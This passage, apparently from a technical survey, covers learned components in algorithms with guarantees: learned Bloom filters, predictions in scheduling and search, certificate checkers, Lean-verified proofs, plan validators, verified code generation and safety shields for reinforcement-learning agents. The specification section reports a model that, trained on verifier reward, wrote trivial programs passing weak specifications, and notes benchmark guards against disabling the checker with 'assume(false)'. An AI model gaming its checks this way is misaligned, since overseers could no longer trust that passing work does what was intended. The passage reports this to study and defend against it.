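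In the learned Bloom filter that Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii describe, a network first classifies each item as a member or non-member of the set. The builder runs the network on the whole set and stores every member it rejects in an ordinary backup Bloom filter. If the network recognises half the members, the backup needs only half the memory it would need for the whole set. The backup checks every item that the network rejects, so the combined filter still accepts every member, however bad the network is.

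The backup can't correct the network when it wrongly accepts an outside item, because the backup checks only items the network rejects. Suppose the network wrongly accepted 0.5% of outside items in testing (an invented figure). With the backup's 0.8% error rate, the whole filter would wrongly accept about 1.3% of outside items. That rate would exceed 10% if users began asking about a kind of outside item that the network accepts 10% of the time. An ordinary filter's error rate doesn't depend on the kind of item, as long as nobody chooses items using knowledge of how the filter computes positions. The guarantee for members also requires the network to give the same outputs as when the builder ran it, so any retraining means rebuilding the backup.

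### Keeping a classical answer in reserve

Robustness is easier to get when an algorithm has the whole input from the start and makes no binding decisions until the end. The user can then run a classical algorithm as well and keep the better answer, as with the hitting set networks.

Baba, Bampis and Mitropoulos (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling*, use predictions to assign jobs to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. Each job may take a different time on each machine. A classical method guarantees a finishing time of at most twice the best, and guaranteeing less than 1.5 times the best is NP-hard. Their algorithm takes predicted machines for the longest jobs, assigns the remaining jobs by standard methods, and can search for a few long jobs that the prediction missed. With accurate predictions, the result comes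 as close to the best schedule as the user chooses, though getting closer takes more computation. The algorithm also keeps the classical schedule as a candidate, so the finishing time is at most twice the best even when the predictions are wrong.

### Learned guidance in exact search

Branch and bound, which the network verifiers use, also solves problems such as finding the cheapest delivery plan. It discards a part of the search if the lower limit on cost in that part is no lower than the cost of the best plan found so far. A neural network can choose which part to split next and how. This doesn't change the limits or the rule for discarding parts, so if the search finishes, its answer is optimal. But bad choices can create so many parts that the search runs out of time.

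A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes, is more vulnerable. For each place it has reached but not yet explored, it adds the distance travelled so far, $g$, to an estimate $h$ of the distance remaining. It next explores the place with the lowest total, and stops when that place is the destination.

If $h$ never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* finds the shortest route. Until the search ends, some place on that route is always in the queue with the correct $g$, and its total $g + h$ is at most the length of the route. A* therefore explores that place before it accepts a longer route.

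The argument fails if $h$ comes from a network that sometimes overestimates the remaining distance. Suppose one route goes through A, in two stretches of length 1, and another goes through B, in stretches of length 1 and 2. If the network estimates the remaining distance as 5 at A and 2 at B, the estimated totals are 6 and 3. A* explores B first, reaches the destination by a route of length 3 and stops, although the route through A has length 2.

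A designer can limit how much bad predictions lengthen the route by keeping a second estimate that never exceeds the true remaining distance, such as the straight-line distance. The network then chooses only among places whose totals under that estimate are within, say, 20% of the lowest. When A* accepts a route, its length is at most 20% above the lowest total. That total never exceeds the length of the shortest route, so the accepted route is at most 20% longer than the shortest one, whatever the network outputs.

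### Tuning an algorithm on past problems

Developers can use past problems to choose an algorithm's settings once, instead of making a prediction for each new problem. Rishi Gupta and Tim Roughgarden analysed this approach in 2016 with the PAC theory used for trained networks, and the field is now known as data-driven algorithm design. The analysis treats each choice of settings as a candidate network, and how poorly it performs on a past problem as that network's error.

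Suppose a rental company has records of 10,000 independent seasons with their predictions, and compares 100 values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1. The ratio always lies between 1 and 3, so with 95% confidence, the average ratio in the records is within about 0.04 of the true average for all 100 values at once. The value with the lowest average in the records therefore has a true average within about 0.08 of the lowest true average among the 100. This bound holds only if future seasons and predictions come from the same distribution as the records, but the worst-case limit of 3 holds for any distribution.

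Many algorithm settings are real numbers, so there are infinitely many values to compare. In branch and bound, for example, a developer might combine two scores for choosing the next split, with weights $\mu$ and $1-\mu$. For a given problem, the range of $\mu$ divides into finitely many intervals, and all values within an interval produce the same search. Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues used this fact in 2018 to bound the number of past problems needed to choose $\mu$.

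### Guarantees and measured performance

Critics object that worst-case guarantees can lead to poor choices in ordinary conditions. Bibbens and colleagues provide some evidence for this from simulations with historical prices from four US electricity grids. A buyer had to buy a fixed amount of electricity over 24 hours, in 96 steps, and paid an extra charge proportional to the largest single purchase. Their algorithm without predictions has the best possible worst-case ratio up to a constant factor, but on average it did worse than buying the same amount at every step. Buying equal amounts would, however, cost about 48 times the optimum if half the prices were zero and the rest were at the assumed maximum.

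Algorithms that used advice came within about 20% of the optimum on average. The advice was the best plan for the prices set in the market a day earlier, not the output of a trained network, and following it blindly was nearly optimal. When the researchers corrupted the advice, blind following got worse in proportion to the corruption, while their own algorithm got worse more slowly.

The proved limits are much weaker than these results. For the settings in the simulation, the theorem guarantees that the algorithm without predictions costs at most about 28 times the optimum. For the algorithm with predictions, the limit is about 131 times when the trust setting is in the middle of its range, while any plan at all would cost at most 288 times the optimum. Even these limits assume that prices stay below a maximum, and about 1% of the real prices exceeded the maximum the researchers chose. The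 simulation is good evidence for using day-ahead prices, but the guarantee adds little reassurance at this trust setting.

Li and colleagues argue that many existing algorithms are too cautious because their designers considered only the worst prediction. In ski rental with a prediction of 60 days and $\lambda = 0.5$, Kumar and colleagues' rule is to buy on day 200, which may cost 2.99 times the best cost. Buying on day 100 would cost the same if the prediction is right, and would never cost more than 1.99 times the best. Li and colleagues design algorithms that make the best trade-off for each prediction, and report improvements in tests on computer power management and trading a stock-market volatility index.

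The later purchase day does help when the prediction is slightly wrong. If the prediction is 95 days and the skier skis for 105, she pays 105 if she planned to buy on day 200, but 199 if she buys on day 100. Li and colleagues call an algorithm brittle if a small prediction error makes its performance much worse, and they propose a version that tolerates errors up to a chosen size.

Deployed systems often have no such guarantee. Zhao and colleagues compare eight systems or types of system that use learned predictions, and only the PGM-index has a proved limit on its running time. Autopilot, which allocates computing resources to running programs, has been evaluated in production, but its safeguards are operational limits and gradual changes rather than proved guarantees.

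Most of the theory also ignores the resources needed to make predictions. Suppose the best possible caching plan misses 1% of requests, and making a prediction takes a tenth as long as handling a miss (both figures are invented). If the system makes a prediction for every request, it spends ten times as long on predictions as the best plan spends on misses, even if every prediction is right. Some researchers have therefore developed caching algorithms that use predictions for only a small fraction of requests.

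## Learned proposals accepted only after a check

The algorithms in the last section use a network's output only as a hint. A network can also propose a complete answer, such as a plan, a proof or a program, which a separate checker then accepts or rejects. This design suits problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Even the best comparison-based method needs about 18.5 million comparisons on average to sort a million items in random order. Checking a sorted list takes much less work. A checker needs 999,999 comparisons to confirm that no item is smaller than the one before it. It must also confirm that the list holds the same items as the input. To make this easy, the sorting program can report each item's position in the input. The checker then compares each item with the input item at that position, and rejects the list if any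 two differ or a position repeats.

The reported positions are a certificate, which is extra output that makes an answer easy to check. A certifying algorithm produces a certificate with every answer. Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues came to favour such algorithms in the 1990s, after a bug in LEDA, their software library. One of its programs tested whether a graph can be drawn flat without crossing edges. It wrongly answered "no" for one graph, and a user sent them a drawing that showed the error.

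The street payments in the camera problem are also a certificate. If a network proposed a set of cameras and a set of payments, a checker could confirm that every street has a camera, that the payments around each junction don't exceed the price there, and that the cameras cost at most twice the total of the payments. Passing these checks would prove that the cameras cost at most twice the minimum for that city, even though training doesn't preserve this guarantee in general.

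Some checks need no certificate but use random numbers. Suppose a program claims that $C$ is the product of two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$. The school method of computing the product takes $n^3$ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster test in 1977. The checker tosses a coin for each entry of a vector $r$ to make it 0 or 1, and accepts if

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications. A correct product always passes. If the product is wrong, the matrix $D = AB - C$ has some entry $d_{ij}$ that isn't zero, and entry $i$ of $Dr$ is

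$$d_{ij}\,r_j + \sum_{k \ne j} d_{ik}\,r_k.$$

Whatever the other coin tosses were, at most one of the two values of $r_j$ makes this zero. The test therefore catches a wrong product with probability at least ½. Twenty repetitions miss it with probability below one in a million, and for $n$ = 10,000 they take about 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion. Unlike the statistical bounds on trained networks, this error bound holds for every pair of matrices, because the only randomness is in the checker's own coin tosses, provided the proposer can't predict them.

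For some problems, only a "yes" answer is easy to check. A checker can confirm in one pass that an assignment of true and false values satisfies a 3-SAT formula, which proves that the formula has a solution. No known type of certificate for "no solution" is always short.

### Soundness without a promised answer

If the checker is sound, every answer it accepts is correct, no matter how the answer was produced. Only the checker has to be trusted, and it is often simple enough to prove correct.

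A sound checker doesn't guarantee that the system will find an answer. If each proposal independently had a 5% chance of being right, 50 attempts would produce an accepted answer about 92% of the time. But a network's attempts at one problem tend to repeat the same mistakes, and on some problems its chance of proposing a right answer may be zero.

A classical fallback restores the guarantee of an answer. The system gives the network a limited time and, if no proposal passes the check, runs an algorithm that always finds an answer. Suppose the classical algorithm takes 100 seconds, a proposal with its check takes 5, and 60% of proposals pass (all invented figures). The average time is then $5 + 0.4 \times 100 = 45$ seconds, but a system with a strict deadline has to allow for the worst case of 105. With these timings, the network saves time on average if more than 5% of its proposals pass.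 If nobody knows in advance how long the classical algorithm will take, the system can alternate between the two methods, which takes at most about twice as long as the classical algorithm alone.

For sorting, the fallback is so fast that a network can't save any time. Theorem proving has a fallback that would eventually prove any provable statement, which is to list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. But this would take far too long for interesting theorems, and it would run forever on a statement with no proof. Practical systems for proofs and programs therefore usually stop without an answer when they reach their compute limit. Exact search with learned branching needs no separate fallback, because the search is already complete.

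### Proofs checked by the Lean kernel

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks a finished proof step by step against fixed logical rules. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces this architecture to an early system, Stanford LCF. Most users build proofs with tactics, which are programs that fill in the details. A faulty tactic or a neural network that writes proofs can waste time, but neither can make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

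Lean also lets users declare new axioms and write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Anyone who accepts a proof must therefore check that it contains no `sorry` and relies only on the standard axioms.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a network that proposes proof steps with a tree search. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether Lean accepted its proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it proved three of the six problems, and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while the human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems found no solution to the other two problems, a kind of failure that a sound checker does not prevent.

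People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, because a mistranslation would have meant solving a different problem. For training, DeepMind used tens of millions of formal problems that a language model had translated from ordinary text. Translation mistakes matter less in training, because the system can still practise on a mistranslated problem and Lean can check a proof or disproof of it.

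OpenAI has since applied its models to open research problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) came with a Lean proof of each result. Quartz (2026) reported that these proofs contained no `sorry` placeholders.

A much larger release followed on 6 October 2026, with 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, so the guarantees vary across the collection.

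For the formalised results, the kernel has checked every logical step. People still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the advertised theorem, and whether the theorem is new or important. The Lean proof may also differ from the one in the manuscript. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen and colleagues at Cambridge studied OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations of fluid motion, and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result stands, but the kernel hasn't checked the argument in the paper.

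The unformalised results have no such check, and OpenAI warned that some of them might contain errors. A day after publication, it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) doesn't say whether any of the three had a Lean proof, so the episode is weak evidence about results with or without one. The same article quotes the mathematician Alex Townsend, who thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the results that lack a Lean proof.

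### Plans checked by a validator

Planning problems also have simple checkers. A formal description of the problem lists the actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. It can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. A validator follows a proposed plan one action at a time, rejects it at the first action whose conditions don't hold, and then checks that the final state meets the goal. This takes time roughly proportional to the plan's length, while finding a plan can take exponentially long.

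In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built a general design on this idea, called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, and a set of critics examines it. Some check hard requirements, such as whether every action is possible, and others may judge style. The system puts the problems they find into a new prompt, and the cycle repeats until every hard critic accepts the plan or the budget runs out. The guarantee comes from the hard critics and covers only the requirements they check. The critics examine the whole plan before it is carried out, unlike a shield, which checks an agent's actions as it runs.

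In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues had compared a sound checker with an unsound one on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote the plans, with up to 15 rounds of feedback:

| Checker | Problems with a correct final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| GPT-4 itself | 55 |
| VAL, a standard plan validator | 88 |

With GPT-4 as the checker, 45 of the final plans were wrong, and GPT-4 had marked 38 of them as correct. With VAL as the checker, the system returned no plan for the other 12 problems, so the user would have known to try something else.

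The check may matter more than the feedback. Kaya Stechly and colleagues found in 2024 that, on several puzzles and planning tasks, asking the model again without explaining the error kept most of the gain, as long as a sound checker picked out the right answers. Atharva Gundawar and colleagues reported in 2024 that LLM-Modulo raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate 4.6-fold, but only to about 20%, on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of planning trips with budgets and other constraints.

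These gains were measured on models from 2023 and 2024. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of a standard set of Blocksworld problems without a validator, but only about 24% of larger ones that needed 20 to 40 steps. A classical planner solved all of them in a fraction of a second on average, so it would be the natural fallback. A language model is more useful when nobody has written the formal description that a classical planner needs, but then the validator has no description to check against either.

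### Programs that come with a proof

A language model can also write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this "vericoding" in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, whose tasks use Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Dafny and Verus (for Rust programs), the programmer adds loop invariants and other hints, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest. Lean requires a fuller proof, but its users have to trust much less software than users of Dafny or Verus, which rely on a large solver and the software that translates programs for it.

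One task resembles column addition. The inputs are two lists of zeros and ones, and the output must be another such list whose value is the sum of the two values. The model receives this specification and has to supply the program, any invariants and the proof. If the checker rejects the result, the model sees the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in all. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models in September 2025:

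| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.2% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The checker identifies the correct solutions, so a user can run all nine models and keep whichever answer passes. The last column therefore describes a usable system. Verus is harder partly because its proofs must account for integers of limited size. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so a Dafny proof of binary search could fail to rule out the overflow that broke Java's version.

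Lean results improved greatly within a year. Yao tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks, of which GPT-5 had solved 22.5% in the original experiment. With the original procedure and its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%. Yao then allowed it to reason before answering, to keep its failed attempts in view and to search Lean's mathematical library:

| Calls to the model per task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
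|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.3% | 36.6% |
| 20 | 79.7% | 44.0% |
| 50 | 95.0% | 57.0% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from the set-up rather than the newer model. Extra attempts also helped much less when a task was too hard for the model. On the 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, going from 10 to 50 calls raised GPT-5.4's score from 19.4% to 87.1%, but GPT-5.4-mini's only from 12.9% to 17.7%.

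The 95.0% isn't directly comparable with the 26.8% for the full Lean set, because Yao chose the three groups of tasks for their quality and left out others whose specifications came from informal descriptions or less reliable sources. The benchmark's programs are also short, typically under 100 lines. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports weak preliminary results on a new benchmark drawn from a real cryptography library.

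### Ordinary code without a proof

Far more often, a language model writes an ordinary program, runs it and reports the output. The computer carries out the program exactly, but nothing checks that it is the right program.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the effect of writing code from the effect of running it. They used 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and NP-hard optimisation, and averaged the results of six models:

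| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 17.2% |
| Writing a program and working through it in words | 17.4% |
| Writing a program and running it in Python | 48.8% |

Writing code made almost no difference unless Python ran it. In 33.1% of cases, running the program gave the right answer when the model's own simulation of it did not, while the reverse happened in 1.6%. This supports the earlier suggestion that much of the benefit of tools comes from reliable execution.

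More than half of the answers were still wrong. The six models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so these rates are weak evidence about current frontier models. But however good the model is, exact execution can't repair a program that solves the wrong problem. If the model tests its program on a few examples, that provides the weakest of the four kinds of assurance. Where the output can be checked quickly, as in sorting, adding that check ensures that every accepted answer is correct without any proof about the program.

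### A proof is only as good as its specification

The main objection to verified code is that the checker compares a program with a formal specification, which may not match what people wanted. Tan encountered this problem while training a model to write Dafny programs, with the verifier's result as the main reward. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1, but when Tan read some of the programs, many were trivial.

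One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least 0:

`ensures result >= 0`

The model's program returned 0 for every input, and Dafny correctly accepted it. Another task was to compute the area of farmland left after roads took up some of it. The specification included a helper function that computed this area, and the model's program called it. This second program gives the right answer, but the model didn't derive the calculation itself.

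In a binary addition task from Yao's thesis, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to convert both strings into Lean's built-in integers, add those and convert the sum back. The attempt failed for unrelated reasons, but if the model had completed the proof, the program would have met the specification, which constrains only the value of the result. The program would still be of little use to someone who wanted an addition routine for a machine without built-in large integers.

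Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of solved tasks by hand, five for each language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and a further 15% had been poorly translated from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but the task was not the one its designers had intended. The translation problems were concentrated in Verus. Yao's selection doesn't remove this risk, since a language model had translated the specifications of 234 of the 423 tasks.

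Mathematical statements can go wrong in similar ways. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the rule $a - b + b = a$ is false for $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. A translator who overlooks this may turn a true theorem into a false one, or a hard problem into an easy one. Even miniF2F, a well-known benchmark of competition problems, has needed repairs, and Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a version with corrected formal statements.

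To reduce the problem, Bursuc and colleagues prevented the models from editing the specification and rejected answers that disabled the checker with commands such as `assume(false)`. These measures stop cheating but don't strengthen a weak specification. They also had a language model compare each translation with the original, but hand inspection still found the errors described above.

Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score every Dafny task for faithfulness to its description, leaked solutions and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334. In a new training run on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop suggests that many of the earlier gains came from poor specifications, but the remaining tasks were also harder, so the drop doesn't measure how many. A larger model that could retry after seeing the verifier's errors did better, solving 5.4% of held-out tasks before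 training and 31.1% after. The filter relies on a language model's judgement, so it carries no guarantee.

A stricter test uses the verifier to prove that only one output meets the specification for each input. The specification for sorting integers passes because only one list contains exactly the input integers in ascending order. The cowbell specification fails because 0 and 1 both satisfy it. The test doesn't suit tasks with several right answers, and a specification can pass it but single out the wrong output. A developer can expose that kind of mistake by running the specification on known input–output pairs, including deliberately wrong outputs that it should reject.

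CLEVER, a benchmark of verified programming in Lean, has a model write a specification from a natural-language description, then requires a proof that this specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by people. The proof requirement catches any difference between the two, but it only works for tasks that already have a correct specification.

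## Safety shields and symbolic policies for learned agents

A checker can reject a bad plan before anyone carries it out. An agent that drives a vehicle chooses a new action many times a second, so the check has to run at every step. It must reject any action that would make a crash unavoidable, even if the crash would happen several steps later.

A shield is a program that blocks any action that might leave the agent unable to stay safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Its example is a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

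### Computing the safe states

Suppose a vehicle is at distance $d$ from a wall and has a speed $v$ of 0, 1, 2 or 3. In each step it changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if $d$ falls below 0.

The designer starts with the set $W_0$ of all states in which the vehicle hasn't crashed, then repeatedly removes the states from which a crash could become unavoidable:

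$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_i \,\}.$$

The words "every possible" matter when something else can also act, such as another driver. In this example each action has only one result, and braking is always the safest choice. The table gives the smallest safe distance for each speed:

| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
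| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

At speed 3, the vehicle can brake to 2 and then moves 2, so round 1 requires a distance of at least 2. Round 1 also requires a distance of at least 1 at speed 2, so round 2 raises the requirement at speed 3 to 2 + 1 = 3. Round 3 changes nothing, so the computation has reached a fixed point and stops. With finitely many states it always stops, because every round before the last removes at least one state. In general, speed $v$ needs a distance of $v(v-1)/2$.

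The shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in the final set $W$. At $d = 3$ and $v = 2$, accelerating would take the vehicle to $d = 0$ at speed 3. It wouldn't have crashed yet, but even if it braked to 2 in the next step, it would hit the wall. The shield therefore blocks acceleration. Keeping the same speed leaves a distance of 1, which is just enough to stop, so the shield allows it.

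$W$ works like a loop invariant. It contains no crashed state, every state in it has at least one allowed action, and allowed actions never lead out of it. By induction, a vehicle that starts in $W$ never crashes, whatever the network outputs. An unfavourable environment can force a crash from any state outside $W$, so the shield blocks only actions that could make a crash unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues call this minimum interference.

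The same method can enforce rules that depend on the past, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds after it opens. The designer adds a timer to the state, so the rule becomes a condition on single states.

A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. The shield doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it also works during training, when the agent's early actions are often close to random.

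### Effects on reward

Shields can also help an agent learn its task. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in two small grid worlds and averaged five runs for each setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the second, an adversary patrolled the grid. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary, while the adversary kept catching the unshielded agent, whose reward stayed low.

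These conditions are favourable because the software generated the shield's model directly from the definition of the grid world. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports similar results for several agents that each observe only part of their surroundings. With the better of its two kinds of shield, the agents in some settings had no collisions and reached the targets at high rates.

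Whether the rules apply during training also matters. *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) gave a maze agent rules about when it can pick up a key, open a door and so on. Without the rules, the agent succeeded in 88.8% of episodes. Applying them only after training gave 90.0%, and applying them during training as well gave 98.2%. A network trained to imitate the rules reached 93.8%, but it can break them, so this version has no guarantee. The rule program also carried out some actions automatically as soon as they became possible, so the gains don't come only from blocking disallowed actions.

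### Backup controllers and barrier functions

Engineers can sometimes avoid computing the full set of safe states. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system most of the time and a simple backup controller stands by. Engineers prove that the backup keeps the system safe if it takes over in any state within a certain region, and a switch transfers control to the backup before the system can leave that region. The complex controller can be a neural network and needs no verification, but the proof depends on the backup controller, the switch and the model of the system.

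In the wall example, the backup brakes as hard as possible, and its region is exactly the shield's set $W$. In more complicated systems, a simple backup may fail in some states from which a better controller could recover. Simplex then intervenes earlier than a shield would. Sha compared the design to that of the Boeing 777, which has a secondary flight controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

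Control barrier functions serve a similar purpose for systems that move continuously. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is at least 0 only in safe states, and allows only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. As $h$ approaches 0, this condition limits how fast it may fall. Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall and can set its speed $u$ directly. With $h = d$, the condition becomes $u \le \alpha d$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the robot may move at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, and at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. If the network outputs 8 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres, a filter lowers this to 5, the closest allowed value. The distance then shrinks at most exponentially and never reaches 0.

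A car can't change its speed instantly, so its barrier function has to include the stopping distance. If the car is travelling at speed $v$, is a distance $d$ from an obstacle and can brake at a rate $b$, a suitable choice is $h = d - v^2/(2b)$. In general, engineers must prove that an allowed action exists in every state where $h$ is at least 0, and they must account for the short intervals between the controller's decisions. With a barrier function they can prove only that the system stays safe, whereas with a Lyapunov function they can prove that it approaches its target. Manganaris and colleagues list both among the certificates that researchers now learn from data. A learned certificate needs its own verification.

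### When some risk is unavoidable

On a slippery road, nearly every action may carry a tiny risk of a crash. A shield that allows only the lowest-risk actions can block almost everything. Alternatively, a shield can allow any action whose risk is within a set limit. Pranger and Könighofer define this risk as the probability of an accident if the agent takes the action and then acts as safely as possible.

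But the agent may not act as safely as possible afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three successive 10% risks, of which the agent can avoid the first two. Suppose the limit is 20%. Taking the first risk and avoiding the second gives a total of 19%, so the shield allows the first. At the second step, taking the second risk again leaves a remaining risk of 19%, so the shield allows it too. An agent that takes both has a total risk of $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1%.

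Heck and colleagues prove that when some risk is permitted, no shield can always keep agents within the limit without interfering with those that already meet it. Suppose an agent is placed in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the acceptable risk of death is 50%. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets this limit, whichever room it is, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to die. When an agent chooses the fatal action in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. A shield that allows the fatal action in both rooms therefore fails to protect the agent that would take it in both, while a shield that blocks it in either room interferes with an agent that meets the limit. If no risk is permitted, the classical shield is both safe and minimally restrictive.

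Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that guarantee the overall limit but may block some acceptable agents. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add exceptions from a record of the agent's past choices, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. The table shows results under a 20% limit for agents that pursued reward without regard to safety. The figures in brackets show the share of the agents' actions that the shield allowed.

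| Task | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Limit on each action | Shield built from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 9.7% (91%) |
| Drone, smaller model | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Drone, larger model | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 20.0% (74%) |

Limiting each action separately failed in two of these tasks, where it blocked nothing. In the third, it was safer and less restrictive than the new shield, but nobody could have relied on that in advance.

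Heck and colleagues can also add the exceptions while the agent is in use, but only between episodes. In the two-room example, a shield that added them during an episode would allow the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered.

### Policies that a verifier can handle

REVEL extends the shield as the agent learns. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, combine a network $f$ with a simple backup policy $g$ and a set of states $\phi$. A verifier has proved that $g$ never leaves $\phi$ and that $\phi$ contains no unsafe state. In state $s$, the agent follows the rule

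$$\text{if every possible result of } f(s) \text{ lies in } \phi, \text{ do } f(s); \text{ otherwise do } g(s).$$

Suppose the first backup policy for the vehicle never drives faster than speed 1, and $\phi$ contains only the states with speeds 0 and 1. The agent can't accelerate to speed 2 even when the wall is 100 units away. REVEL trains the network for a while under this restriction, then searches for a new backup policy that behaves more like the combined agent and can still be proved safe. The new backup policy's set $\phi$ may include higher speeds. REVEL repeats this cycle, and every policy the agent uses throughout is safe.

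The backup policies divide the states into regions and apply a linear formula in each, so REVEL has to verify only these formulas, not the network. Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control problems and report that it kept exploration safe in many cases where Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method for safe learning, did not. REVEL also found better policies than methods whose shield stays fixed. Their theory gives a weaker performance guarantee when the backup acts often, because the network learns little from actions it didn't choose.

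Another approach replaces the network completely with a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of tests such as "is the speed above 2?" and so divides the states into boxes with one action each. Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, a method for extracting such trees from networks, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). *MAVIPER* (2022) describes VIPER as a variation of DAgger, with the network as the expert and a tree as the learner. VIPER gives more weight to states in which the worst action would do more harm. For a pole balanced on a cart, for example, a wrong push matters more when the pole is about to fall than when it is upright.

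Bastani and colleagues proved that their trees balance the pole for the first 10 steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined longer runs of three VIPER trees and three trees trained by another method. All six averaged at least 490 out of 500 points in the trials used to select them, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps. One VIPER tree failed from 12 of 100 million random starting states. Testing that tree for 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing such a failure.

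VESPA, König and colleagues' own method, uses failed proofs to improve a tree. When reachability analysis finds a box of states that contains an unsafe one, VESPA traces the box back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes there. It then verifies the new tree and repeats the process. König and colleagues compared it with the same procedure using only ordinary starting states:

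| Measure | Before | VESPA | Ordinary starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: steps proved safe, on average | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Pole: average reward, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Car in a valley: runs with a full proof | none | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Car in a valley: average reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Much of the improvement therefore came from repeated training and verification, and the failed proofs added a smaller benefit. On the pole task, trees with longer proofs earned lower rewards, and no tree had a proof for all 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The proof for the car establishes the goal of the task, which is that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every permitted starting position.

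### What the guarantees depend on

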